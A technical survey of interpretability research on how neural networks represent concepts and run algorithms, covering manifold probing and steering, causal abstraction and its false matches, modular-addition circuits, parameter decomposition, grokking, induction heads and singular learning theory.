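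Suppose the observer starts by assigning a probability of one third to each of the three states, then sees a token that the first state emits 80 percent of the time and the other two emit 10 percent of the time each. The probabilities become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the observer then adjusts them for a possible change of state. Because the three probabilities always add up to 1, every belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this process, the points the observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

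The researchers trained a transformer only to predict the next token, then found a plane in its residual stream where the activations closely resembled the predicted fractal. The match was better when the loss was lower. The transformer had learned to represent the observer's beliefs, although the training data never included the hidden states.

The ideal observer updates its beliefs one token at a time, whereas attention combines many earlier tokens at once. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that activations form a different fractal just after the attention step but match the ideal beliefs in the final layer. The final shape therefore reflects the information the model needs, and the intermediate shape is evidence of how the model calculates it. The evidence for this match between theory and network so far comes from small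 transformers trained on artificial data.

### Finding a curve among other information

In a language model, a curve for one concept shares the activations with everything else the model represents. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, defines this situation and gives a method for recovering one curve. A concept has a range of values *z*, such as an interval of years. A continuous map φ sends different values to different points, which together form the manifold. Several concepts are in superposition if the activations *x* are a sum

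*x* = φ₁(*z*₁) + φ₂(*z*₂) + … + φₘ(*z*ₘ) + η

where η is the contribution of everything else. If every φ moves along a single direction, this is ordinary superposition.

An ordinary probe for years tries to predict the year itself. Modell's Manifold Probe also searches for functions of the year, *f*(*z*), that a linear probe can predict well. After finding the best one, it looks for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. A penalty keeps the functions smooth. For weekdays, it could find the cosine and the sine. A second regression then finds the direction *u* that the model uses for each function, and these combine into the curve:

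φ(*z*) = *f*₁(*z*)*u*₁ + *f*₂(*z*)*u*₂ + …

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2's activations for 29,503 songs, films and books. The best function was close to the release year, and together with the others it roughly separated the decades. Adding points from the curve to a title's activations shifted the model's answers towards the chosen year, though the size of the effect depended on the layer and the target. The method requires someone to name the concept and supply its values, and it might need tens of thousands of examples for the largest models. It also assumes that the concept's value is independent of the rest of the text.

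### Do shapes refute the linear view?

According to Engels and colleagues, the linear hypothesis has historically combined the claim that every representation lies along a line with the claim that activations are sums of a few representations. Circles and curves contradict the first claim but not the second, because a representation that lies on a curve can still be added to others. They can therefore be read as refuting the hypothesis or as extending it. Engels and colleagues extend it by restating superposition with nearly perpendicular subspaces in place of directions.

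In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether moving activations in a straight line is enough to steer a model. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations over all prompts with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activations from one answer to another, such as Tuesday to Friday, either in a straight line or along the curve. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 22 percent of the way from the centre to the edge, where the signal for any day is weak.

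Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through Wednesday and Thursday in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-consecutive days. In some tests, unrelated words had a higher combined probability near the midpoint than any single answer. The researchers also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model normally produces.

| Concept | Straight line | Along the curve |
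| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs change in the normal order. For weekdays, the path they found matched the curve with an *R*² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise reports that steering in a straight line pushes a model's predictions away from the intended distribution, and that steering along the curve keeps them closer.

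These results are strong evidence against the idea that each concept has a single direction, at least for ordered concepts. They don't show whether curves combine by addition, because Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activations with points on each path instead of adding a change to the existing activations. An experiment could test addition by measuring the step from Tuesday to Wednesday in one set of sentences and adding the same vector in very different sentences. The curve would extend the linear view if that vector worked equally well everywhere, but if every context needed its own vector, addition would fail as well as the idea of a single direction per concept.

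The line-break study comes close to this experiment. The vectors that changed the count in the 42-character example were averages over a whole dataset, and they worked when the researchers added them to one prompt. Modell's steering is weaker evidence of the same kind. But some of Haiku's count entries respond mainly in long lines or near the end of a line, so the count may not be fully separate from the width. Current evidence favors the extension, but few studies have tested addition directly.

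Wurgaft and colleagues' language experiments also used concepts whose values, such as the days of the week, are possible answers, so the order of the days was visible in the output. Their method needs a label for every activation, but *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) proposes a way to learn the curve without labels. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether refusal or sycophancy has such a shape, and whether steering along curves can control an intermediate quantity in a calculation.

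## When a network counts as running a particular algorithm

Directions, dictionaries and curves describe what a network stores, but an algorithm also needs steps that turn one stored quantity into the next. Researchers use the word "circuit" for a set of features, and the weights connecting them, that carries out such steps. The car detector in InceptionV1 is an example.

Researchers usually argue that part of a network is the circuit for a task by showing that the network fails at the task when they remove that part. This evidence can be misleading, as a study of a computer chip shows. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, the processor of an early Atari console, down to its 3,510 transistors. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it and applied standard methods from neuroscience, including disabling the transistors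 one at a time. Disabling some of them stopped only one of the games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game, so a neuroscientist who concluded that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong.

Geiger and colleagues cite the study among works arguing that even with unlimited access to a system's parts, we would still be far from explaining what it does. Furman uses it to caution against treating a failed search for a program as proof that none exists. On either reading, researchers need a specific algorithm to look for and a test that could reject it.

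### Testing a proposed algorithm

The most developed test is causal abstraction. Researchers match each variable of a proposed algorithm to a part of the network. They then replace that part's activations on one input with its activations on another, as in activation patching, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would if the matching variable were swapped in the same way.

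A standard example is the task (a==b)==(c==d), where == means "is the same as". The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists give animals a version with pairs of shapes. People and chimpanzees can solve it, but pigeons so far have not. The obvious algorithm computes *left* = (a==b) and *right* = (c==d), then checks whether they are equal.

Geiger and colleagues wrote a small network by hand that does this. Its first two neurons compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), which are both zero only when a equals b. Their sum is the difference *p* between a and b. Two more neurons give the difference *q* between c and d in the same way. The remaining layers compute

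ReLU(|*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*))

and an output of zero means "true". For whole numbers from 0 to 9, this always gives the right answer. To test whether the first two neurons hold *left*, take the inputs (3, 3, 5, 8) and (1, 4, 2, 2) and copy those neurons' values from the second run into the first.

| Run | *p* | *q* | Output | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 3, 5, 8) | 0 | 3 | 0.03 | False |
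| (1, 4, 2, 2) | 3 | 0 | 0.03 | False |
| First input, with the first two neurons from the second | 3 | 3 | 0 | True |

The algorithm predicts this result because *left* and *right* are now both false and therefore agree. Neither input gives "true" by itself, so the swap can't have just copied over a finished answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how closely the network's outputs match the algorithm's after such swaps, with 1 as a perfect score.

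Trained networks are rarely this tidy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore describes a gradient-descent search for a rotation of a layer's axes that makes the swaps work. In a network trained on the equality task, no group of individual neurons matched the algorithm, but a rotation revealed both equalities.

### When the mapping does the work

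A rotation is a simple redescription of a layer, but more complex redescriptions can make a network appear to run an algorithm that it doesn't. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit with two internal parts. One records whether a equals b, but the rest of the circuit doesn't use that information. The other computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, as a lookup table could.

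This circuit never compares c with d separately. But its two parts agree exactly when c equals d, so a researcher can define *right* as "the two parts agree". Switching *left* from true to false while holding *right* fixed must leave the parts agreeing or disagreeing as before, so the redescription has to flip the part that holds the final answer. The output then changes as the algorithm predicts, as it does for every other swap. But the redescription itself has performed the algorithm's last step. No rotation of the two parts could do this, because no weighted sum of two yes-or-no values can indicate whether they agree.

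Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If the map may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, with every swap of values taken from real inputs giving the predicted output. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
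- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption, that no two inputs share the same activations, matters most because it lets a flexible enough map recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and output activations that produce that answer. The assumption is also realistic, since Sutter and colleagues show that it almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

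The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to learn one. They trained a three-layer network on the equality task until it was more than 99 percent accurate. With rotations, the score for the two-equalities algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network had finished using those variables by then. With a non-linear map, the score was close to perfect in every layer, and it was above 80 percent even on an untrained network with random weights. However, an algorithm that stores the value of a and then computes the answer in one step scored only about 50 percent with every map. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, since the activations do seem to contain a's value.

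They then used Pythia language models on the task of naming who receives an object. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names are ordered "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with the smaller models, and reached 100 percent on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored nearly perfectly from the start of training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

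A network with random weights isn't running an algorithm for this task, so its perfect score must come from the map. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with flexible probes, which could learn random tags on their own. Testing the map on new material is a partial safeguard. The learned map scored low when the training and test sentences used different names.

Allowing only rotations would exclude most of these false matches, but the test would then miss any variable that the network doesn't store linearly. Sutter and colleagues observe that the scores of rotations follow the model's own learning more closely, which makes the linear view attractive, but they say they can't formally justify that intuition. They recommend deciding case by case. To decide on principle, we would need a theory of representation that tells us which forms of storage a network can use. This is the strongest support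 so far for the claim that representation comes first, because without such a theory the statement "this network runs this algorithm" has no definite meaning.

### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a linear map isn't always safe either. Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first is −1 for a male subject and 1 for a female one, and it doesn't affect which verb the model chooses. The second is negative when the next verb is singular and positive when it is plural. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1), so the model continues both with "is".

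A researcher could redescribe the layer with two new variables, the first number and the second minus the first. The man's sentence becomes (−1, 0). Replacing its first variable with the woman's value gives (1, 0). In the original numbers, this is (1, 0 + 1) = (1, 1), so the model continues with "are". The swap makes it look as if the model uses plural verbs after female subjects, although it never does so normally. This happens because the new variables link a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output.

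Sutter and colleagues found such a map for this false rule in Pythia 1B. They also found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B, where the supposed variable was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one, so swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not align the model with this variable, but a slightly more flexible map, which also stretched and skewed two dimensions, could. Yet when the researchers deleted those two dimensions, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. The model may have compensated for the loss, but the result suggests that it hardly needs those dimensions.

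The researchers also suggest detecting these false features by checking where the model's activations lie before anyone intervenes. In a real case, such as a verb agreeing with a singular or plural subject, the activations for each kind of sentence already lie in the region that produces the matching verb. In a false case, the two kinds of input differ along one direction, but the output changes along a perpendicular one. A swap test should therefore include this check.

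### One function, two mechanisms

Even with a fair map, researchers may disagree about which algorithm describes a network. The Clock and Pizza procedures for modular addition are the best-known example. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them by the score that each gives to a candidate answer *c*:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the second formula comes from averaging two points, because their average lies closer to the centre when they are further apart. In a Pizza network, the score of the right answer should therefore depend on the distance between *a* and *b*.

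They measured this dependence on a scale where a low value means that distance largely determines the score. The value was 0.17 for a network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one that learned its attention. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent. The two networks may differ because the Clock has to multiply its inputs, which learned attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

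Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who found a Pizza-like disc in both of these networks, explain why it should appear. They model the input to each first-layer neuron as

cos(θ*a* + φ) + cos(θ*b* + ψ)

where θ*a* and θ*b* are the two numbers' angles and the network learns the shifts φ and ψ. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the whole group depends on only two quantities, cos θ*a* + cos θ*b* and sin θ*a* + sin θ*b*. These are the coordinates of the Pizza's average, apart from a factor of two. If the shifts are unrelated, the group keeps all four sines and cosines, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Under this model, neither case produces a Clock.

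Across hundreds of trained networks, fixed and learned attention gave nearly the same distribution of shifts. The torus appeared in networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of adding their vectors first. The disc is a flattened version of the torus, so the researchers assign all these networks to one family. Their evidence covers only modular addition.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues for one family at a more abstract level. With 91 possible answers, a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and a remainder of 10 after division by 13 identify the answer as 10. A prime such as 59 has no such factors, so each group of neurons instead picks out answers that are close together on its own circle, and the groups jointly narrow the answer down. The theory predicts that the number of circles grows logarithmically with the number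 of possible answers. Measurements on both attention designs and on networks without attention fit this well.

Both accounts can be correct, because causal abstraction allows several levels of description. Geiger and colleagues compare this to stochastic gradient descent, a single algorithm that programmers can implement in many ways. The Clock may not occur in trained networks, which would make it a poor example of two mechanisms for one function. The disc and torus networks are a better example, because they give the same answers but store different quantities after the first layer. At the more abstract level, however, they run the same algorithm.

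### Identifying an algorithm by what is easy to learn next

In *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, the philosopher John Morrison (2024) proposes a definition that needs no map. He starts with a function that sends 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 6, 8 and 10. A network could compute it by doubling the input and adding two, or by adding one and then doubling. Both methods always give the same output, so researchers usually look inside the network for a part that holds 2*x* or *x* + 1. Morrison notes that they have found such parts in only a handful of cases.

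Morrison instead measures how quickly the network learns a new function. A network that computes 2*x* + 2 needs one adjustment to reach 4*x* + 2 but two to reach 4*x* + 4. A network that computes 2(*x* + 1) needs one adjustment to reach 4*x* + 4, which is 4(*x* + 1), but two to reach 4*x* + 2, which is 4(*x* + ½). A network that memorised four answers has to change each one separately, so it has no advantage in learning either function.

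Morrison trained two small networks that differed only in their starting weights, then retrained each on six related functions. One learned 4*x* + 4 and similar functions faster, and the other learned 4*x* + 2 and similar functions faster. Morrison concludes that the first network does not compute 2*x* + 2 and the second does not compute 2(*x* + 1).

If this definition works, researchers could tell which algorithm a network runs without knowing how it represents the steps, which would undercut the claim that questions about representation must be answered first. But they would still have to propose the candidate algorithms and decide what counts as one adjustment. Which algorithm the network counts as running also depends on the learning rule and the training data, as Morrison accepts, so retraining the same weights with a different rule could change the answer. Researchers also couldn't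 use learning speed to find where a step happens, which they would need to know to alter it.

### Networks without tidy parts

All these approaches assume that a network has an algorithm worth describing. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training often produces a messier structure, which they call a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network encodes the same regularity several times in disconnected pieces. It is entangled if changing one property disturbs others that should be independent of it.

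"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning: The Fractured Entangled Representation Hypothesis" compares small networks that each draw a single picture by converting a pixel's coordinates into a colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Others learned to copy the same pictures by gradient descent. The two kinds of network produced almost identical pictures but were very different inside. In the evolved network for a skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing weights distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts.

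This is a clearer example of two mechanisms producing the same output than the Clock and the Pizza. It's weaker evidence about language models, because a network that draws one picture never has to handle new inputs and so would gain little from building reusable parts. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that the result extends to large models.

Freeborn (2026) reaches a similar view from philosophy in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. A network with ReLU neurons divides its possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function within each. Freeborn argues that networks often capture real regularities, but that their competence is frequently spread across fragments, each reliable only on a limited range of inputs. If so, a proposed algorithm might pass swap tests on one group of inputs and fail on another, and no single compact algorithm would describe the whole network.

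### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of very simple pieces. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each piece as reading how far the activations point in one direction and writing that amount along another.

The pieces must add up to the original weights, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. A lookup table could satisfy both conditions by using a separate piece for every training example and one more to make up the total. The newer methods therefore also require that the output stay the same when researchers remove any combination of the unneeded pieces. The lookup table fails this test because leaving in pieces that belong to other examples would change the output. The requirement guards against the kind of trivial solution that makes unrestricted maps useless in causal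 abstraction.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* chooses the pieces to remove at random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an adversary to search for the most damaging removals. The paper applies this method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which used about 10,000 pieces in total and an average of 205 per token.

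The researchers measured what they had lost by finding the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of original training needed to match it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Every piece with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
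| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last rows mean that the selected pieces predict text as well as the model did about a tenth of the way through its training. That is a large loss, though an earlier sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries recovered only 10 percent on this measure when it replaced one layer of GPT-4. Results from different models may not be directly comparable.

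When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while comparable dictionaries used nearly all their entries. The method also separates computations that several attention heads share. For example, one piece responds to the word "it" and another to forms of "to be", and together they detect phrases such as "it is".

The robustness requirement is only partly met. The divergence between the altered and original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, but 40.2 after 320 steps, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces changes the predictions a great deal. The researchers doubt that perfect robustness is desirable, since an adversary can exploit random noise in unused parts, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

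They also edited the model by hand, changing one piece's output so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", turning ":" into the surprised face ":o". Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on ten examples affected nearby text less than the manual edit did, but affected other text more. The researchers describe the edit as a cherry-picked example.

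The computation required is another obstacle to decomposing larger models. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, separate only the parts that handle chosen inputs and leave the rest in one large remainder. They extracted the part of a four-block model that handles CSS, the code that styles web pages, with about 7 percent of the computation that a full decomposition had taken. In a 12-block model, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on other inputs.

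Bushnaq and colleagues argue that their approach assumes less about representation than dictionaries do, because every combination of pieces is a possible setting of the original network's weights. It still assumes that mechanisms are made of simple pieces, and they acknowledge that they have no principled way to measure how simple a piece's computation is. Their diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another but are not enough to calculate the model's output. They have found candidate parts of the algorithm, but not yet the procedure that connects them.

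## How internal structure forms during training

Once researchers know what algorithm a trained network uses, they can look for the algorithm's parts in copies saved earlier in training. Theories of algorithm formation are meant to explain when those parts appear and why training ends with one algorithm rather than another. Some refer to what the network's internal states represent, while others use only quantities such as the loss or the size of the weights. Comparing the two kinds is a way to test whether a theory needs an account of representation.

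### Grokking as a time course

Small networks sometimes get all their training examples right long before they do well on new ones. Power and colleagues first reported this delay, called grokking, in 2022. The modular addition network with 113 numbers is the standard case. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did poorly on unseen pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 percent.

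The network appears to discover the trigonometric method suddenly. To check, Nanda and colleagues tracked its loss with and without its five key frequencies. The restricted loss, computed with only those frequencies, falls as the trigonometric method starts to work. The excluded loss, computed on the training pairs without those frequencies, stays low while the network can answer from memory and rises as it comes to depend on the trigonometric method.

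| Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network first memorised the training pairs. It then built the trigonometric circuit over about 8,000 passes, during which its ordinary training and test losses barely changed. Its performance on unseen pairs jumped only in the last period, when it removed the memorised solution. Until then, that solution was probably still adding wrong scores on those pairs.

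Weight decay, which Furman credits for the trigonometric method, seems to drive the switch. The sum of the squared weights fell while the circuit formed and dropped sharply during the cleanup, and the networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between a memorising circuit, which needs larger weights to store more pairs, and the trigonometric circuit, which needs weights of the same size for any number of pairs. Above some number of training pairs, the trigonometric circuit therefore needs smaller weights. According to Barez and colleagues, experiments confirmed two predictions of this account. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on a much smaller dataset. In semi-grokking, a network trained near the threshold generalises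 only partly.

### Predicting the delay

Newer theories can predict when the jump will come, at least in simple settings, which Nanda and colleagues could not do. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, considers a network that already fits its training data. Some changes to its weights don't affect any training answer, so only weight decay acts on them. Each step shrinks them by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. In Nanda and colleagues' network that fraction was 0.001, so weight decay alone would remove about 63 percent of what remains every 1,000 steps. Kim solves the linear case exactly and finds that the delay in modular addition follows the predicted scaling.

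*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports the same inverse relationship across a grid of 7,560 settings for addition with 23 numbers. But *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted 297 runs and found a weaker effect. In that fit, doubling the weight decay shortens the wait by 36 percent, compared with 50 percent under the inverse law. The share of all possible examples used for training had a steeper effect. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a study in which too much weight decay stopped the network from forming the representation it needed.

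These theories don't need an account of representation to make predictions about the delay, since those predictions don't involve circles or frequencies. But without one, they can't explain why the method that remains is trigonometric.

A warning sign may not need such an account either. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes a proposal to track how evenly a network's activations vary across directions. The score runs from 0 to 1 and crosses about 0.61 before the network generalises. Unlike restricted loss, it can be computed from the activations alone, without knowing the five frequencies in advance. It could indicate that a general procedure is forming, though not which one.

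### Induction heads

Language models form one well-studied circuit much more abruptly. Suppose the name "Ottoline Brask" appears early in a text. When "Ottoline" appears again, a model can predict "Brask" even if the name was not in its training data. One attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Brask" records that "Ottoline" came just before. At the second "Ottoline", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that record to attend to "Brask" and raise its probability. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so the model isn't looking up common pairs.

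Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early on, visible as a bump in the training loss. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, measured by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of this improvement changed too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the benefit of earlier text. For large models, the evidence that these heads produce most of the benefit is mainly correlational.

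Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of weight updates before the heads appear:

*U* ≈ 574,000 / (*B*⁰·³⁷ *C*⁰·⁶²)

*B* is the number of texts in each update and *C* is the number of tokens in each text. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Using 512 such texts lowers the number of updates to about 780 but raises the number of tokens to roughly 410 million. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Texts with more repeated word pairs produced stronger heads but did not make them appear earlier. The heads never formed with texts of 16 tokens or fewer.

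Part of the abruptness comes from measuring accuracy, which changes only when the right token ranks first. A model could move that token from 50,257th place to second without any gain in accuracy. But the heads' attention patterns also changed abruptly, slightly before accuracy did. This differs from grokking, where the circuit grew slowly before test accuracy improved. Aoyama and colleagues' models also saw each text only once, so there was no long period of perfect training accuracy during which weight decay could act.

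The jump may occur because neither head is much use without the other. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) found that removing the two heads that record previous tokens cut one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01. The same study copied a whole induction circuit from a trained model into a network with random weights. After 30 million words of further training, the network had about 80 percent of the advantage that starting with all the trained model's weights would have given it. That full advantage shrank with further training. After 10 million words, the fully pretrained model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 45 percent lower than that of a model with a random start, but after 300 million words it was only 1 percent lower.

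As with the delay in grokking, a formula that leaves out representation predicts well when induction heads form. But Aoyama and colleagues could fit the formula only because earlier work had established what an induction head does and how to recognise one.

### An algorithm that forms by merging states

Recurrent networks read one symbol at a time and carry an internal state from each symbol to the next. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) uses experiments with these networks to give an account of how and why an algorithm forms. The networks had to read a sequence of zeros and ones and output whether the number of ones was odd. A network with 100 neurons trained on every sequence of up to ten symbols could end up handling sequences of 10,000.

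The researchers described each network as a finite automaton, which is a set of states with a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the symbol read. They treated the network's activations after reading a sequence as its state, so two sequences led to the same state if they produced the same activations. The ideal automaton for this task has two states, "even" and "odd". Reading a 1 switches between them, and reading a 0 changes nothing.

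At first the network had only a few distinct states and gave random outputs. Training then gave each sequence its own state, so the states formed a branching tree, in effect a lookup table with 2,047 entries if it includes the empty sequence. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. If "11" and "0" come to produce identical activations, for example, any further symbols will have the same effect on both. After enough mergers, every symbol led from one existing state to another, and the network began to answer correctly at all lengths at once.

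Gradient descent can cause mergers because a network's output changes smoothly with its internal state. If two sequences need the same answer and the network already gets one right, moving the other's state closer to it will usually improve the other answer. To work out when the states meet, van Rossem and Saxe treat them as two points that training can move freely, and approximate the rest of the network as linear near them. The final squared distance is

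*D* = *A*/2 + √(*A*²/4 + *B*²)

*B* measures how much the correct outputs differ when the same symbols follow both sequences. *A* is the initial squared distance between the states, minus a term that grows with the amount of relevant training data and with how far apart the outputs are relative to the states. If *A* is −2 and *B* is 0, *D* is 0 and the states merge. If *A* is 2 and *B* is 0, *D* is 2. If *A* is −2 and *B* is 1, *D* is 0.41, so states that need different answers stay apart.

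For small starting weights, the condition that *A* is negative becomes approximately

*C* < *N* × *G*ⁿ⁻ᵐ

*C* is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture, and *N* is the number of continuations of the pair in the training data. *G*, which is below 1, is the factor by which the starting weights shrink distances at each step. The exponents *m* and *n* are the lengths of the shorter sequence and the shortest continuation. With *G* = 0.5 and *n* = 0, the right-hand side is 4*N* when the shorter sequence has two symbols and 256*N* when it has eight. States for longer sequences should therefore merge more readily, and more data and smaller starting weights should also make merging easier.

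The experiments matched these predictions. All 103,460 pairs that merged needed the same outputs after every possible continuation. As the researchers added data or reduced the starting weights, accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols jumped from 50 to 100 percent. States for short sequences often failed to merge, so the trained networks had many more than two states. A standard method for removing duplicate states reduced one network to the ideal automaton. In a second version of the theory, two states that move at different speeds can drift apart before they meet, which explains why the tree comes first.

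The theory includes no weight decay or noise, so in principle gradient descent alone can turn the table into an algorithm. Grokking in modular addition did need regularisation, and the two cases may have different causes even though both networks memorise first. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results on other tasks that a finite automaton can solve. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, however, they found mergers only in the attention patterns, not in the hidden activations.

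Their theory also bears on whether representation comes first. They begin by choosing how to describe the network, because they consider its weights "a complete but poor representation". Reordering the neurons, for example, changes the list of weights but not the algorithm. They also consider the shape of the activations insufficient, since it doesn't directly reveal the computation. They could say what it means for an algorithm to form only after they had settled on automata as the description. This account of representation is modest, because it requires knowing when two states are the same but not what directions or features they contain. It works here because the task has a finite set of states, and they accept that more complex or continuous data may need other mathematical objects.

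### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory offers a reason why a simple procedure might win even if a more complicated one fits the data better. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, set out its central result, which in simplified form is

*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

*F* is the free energy of a region of weight space, *n* is the number of training examples, and *L* is the loss at the region's best point. The local learning coefficient, *λ*, measures the complexity of the solution. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it on the data. Of two regions, the one with the lower free energy has the higher probability after the update.

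After *n* examples, most of the probability in a region lies on weights whose loss is within about 1/*n* of the best. The volume of those weights shrinks roughly as *n* to the power −*λ*, and each carries a factor of about *e* to the power −*nL*. Multiplying the volume by this factor and taking the negative logarithm gives the two terms of the formula.

*λ* measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the permitted loss falls. Suppose the loss depends on one weight as *w*². If the permitted loss falls to a hundredth, the permitted range of *w* falls to a tenth, and *λ* is ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, the range falls only to about a third, and *λ* is ¼. If the weight belongs to a dead neuron, the range doesn't shrink at all and the weight adds nothing to *λ*. A solution with many such degeneracies is simple in this sense even if the network is huge.

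Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a *λ* of 10, while solution B is more accurate but more complex, with a loss of 0.09 and a *λ* of 40.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1,000 + 92 = 1,092 | 900 + 368 = 1,268 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 + 106 = 4,106 | 3,600 + 424 = 4,024 |

Solution A is more probable at 10,000 examples and B at 40,000. Because probability depends exponentially on free energy, a gradual increase in data can change the solution abruptly, in this case at about 31,000 examples. If the formula were exact, A would be about 10,000 times more probable than B at 30,000 examples, and B would be more than 6,000 times more probable than A at 32,000.

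Nobody can calculate *λ* directly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. In the usual method, which Lau and colleagues developed, they start at the trained weights and move the weights in random steps, while the gradient and an extra pull towards the starting point keep them nearby. They then multiply the average rise in loss by *n*/log *n*, where *n* is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, an average rise of 0.0092 gives a *λ* of about 10, and a rise of 0.037 gives about 40. The estimate can depend on settings such as the step size, so comparisons between checkpoints are usually more reliable than single values.

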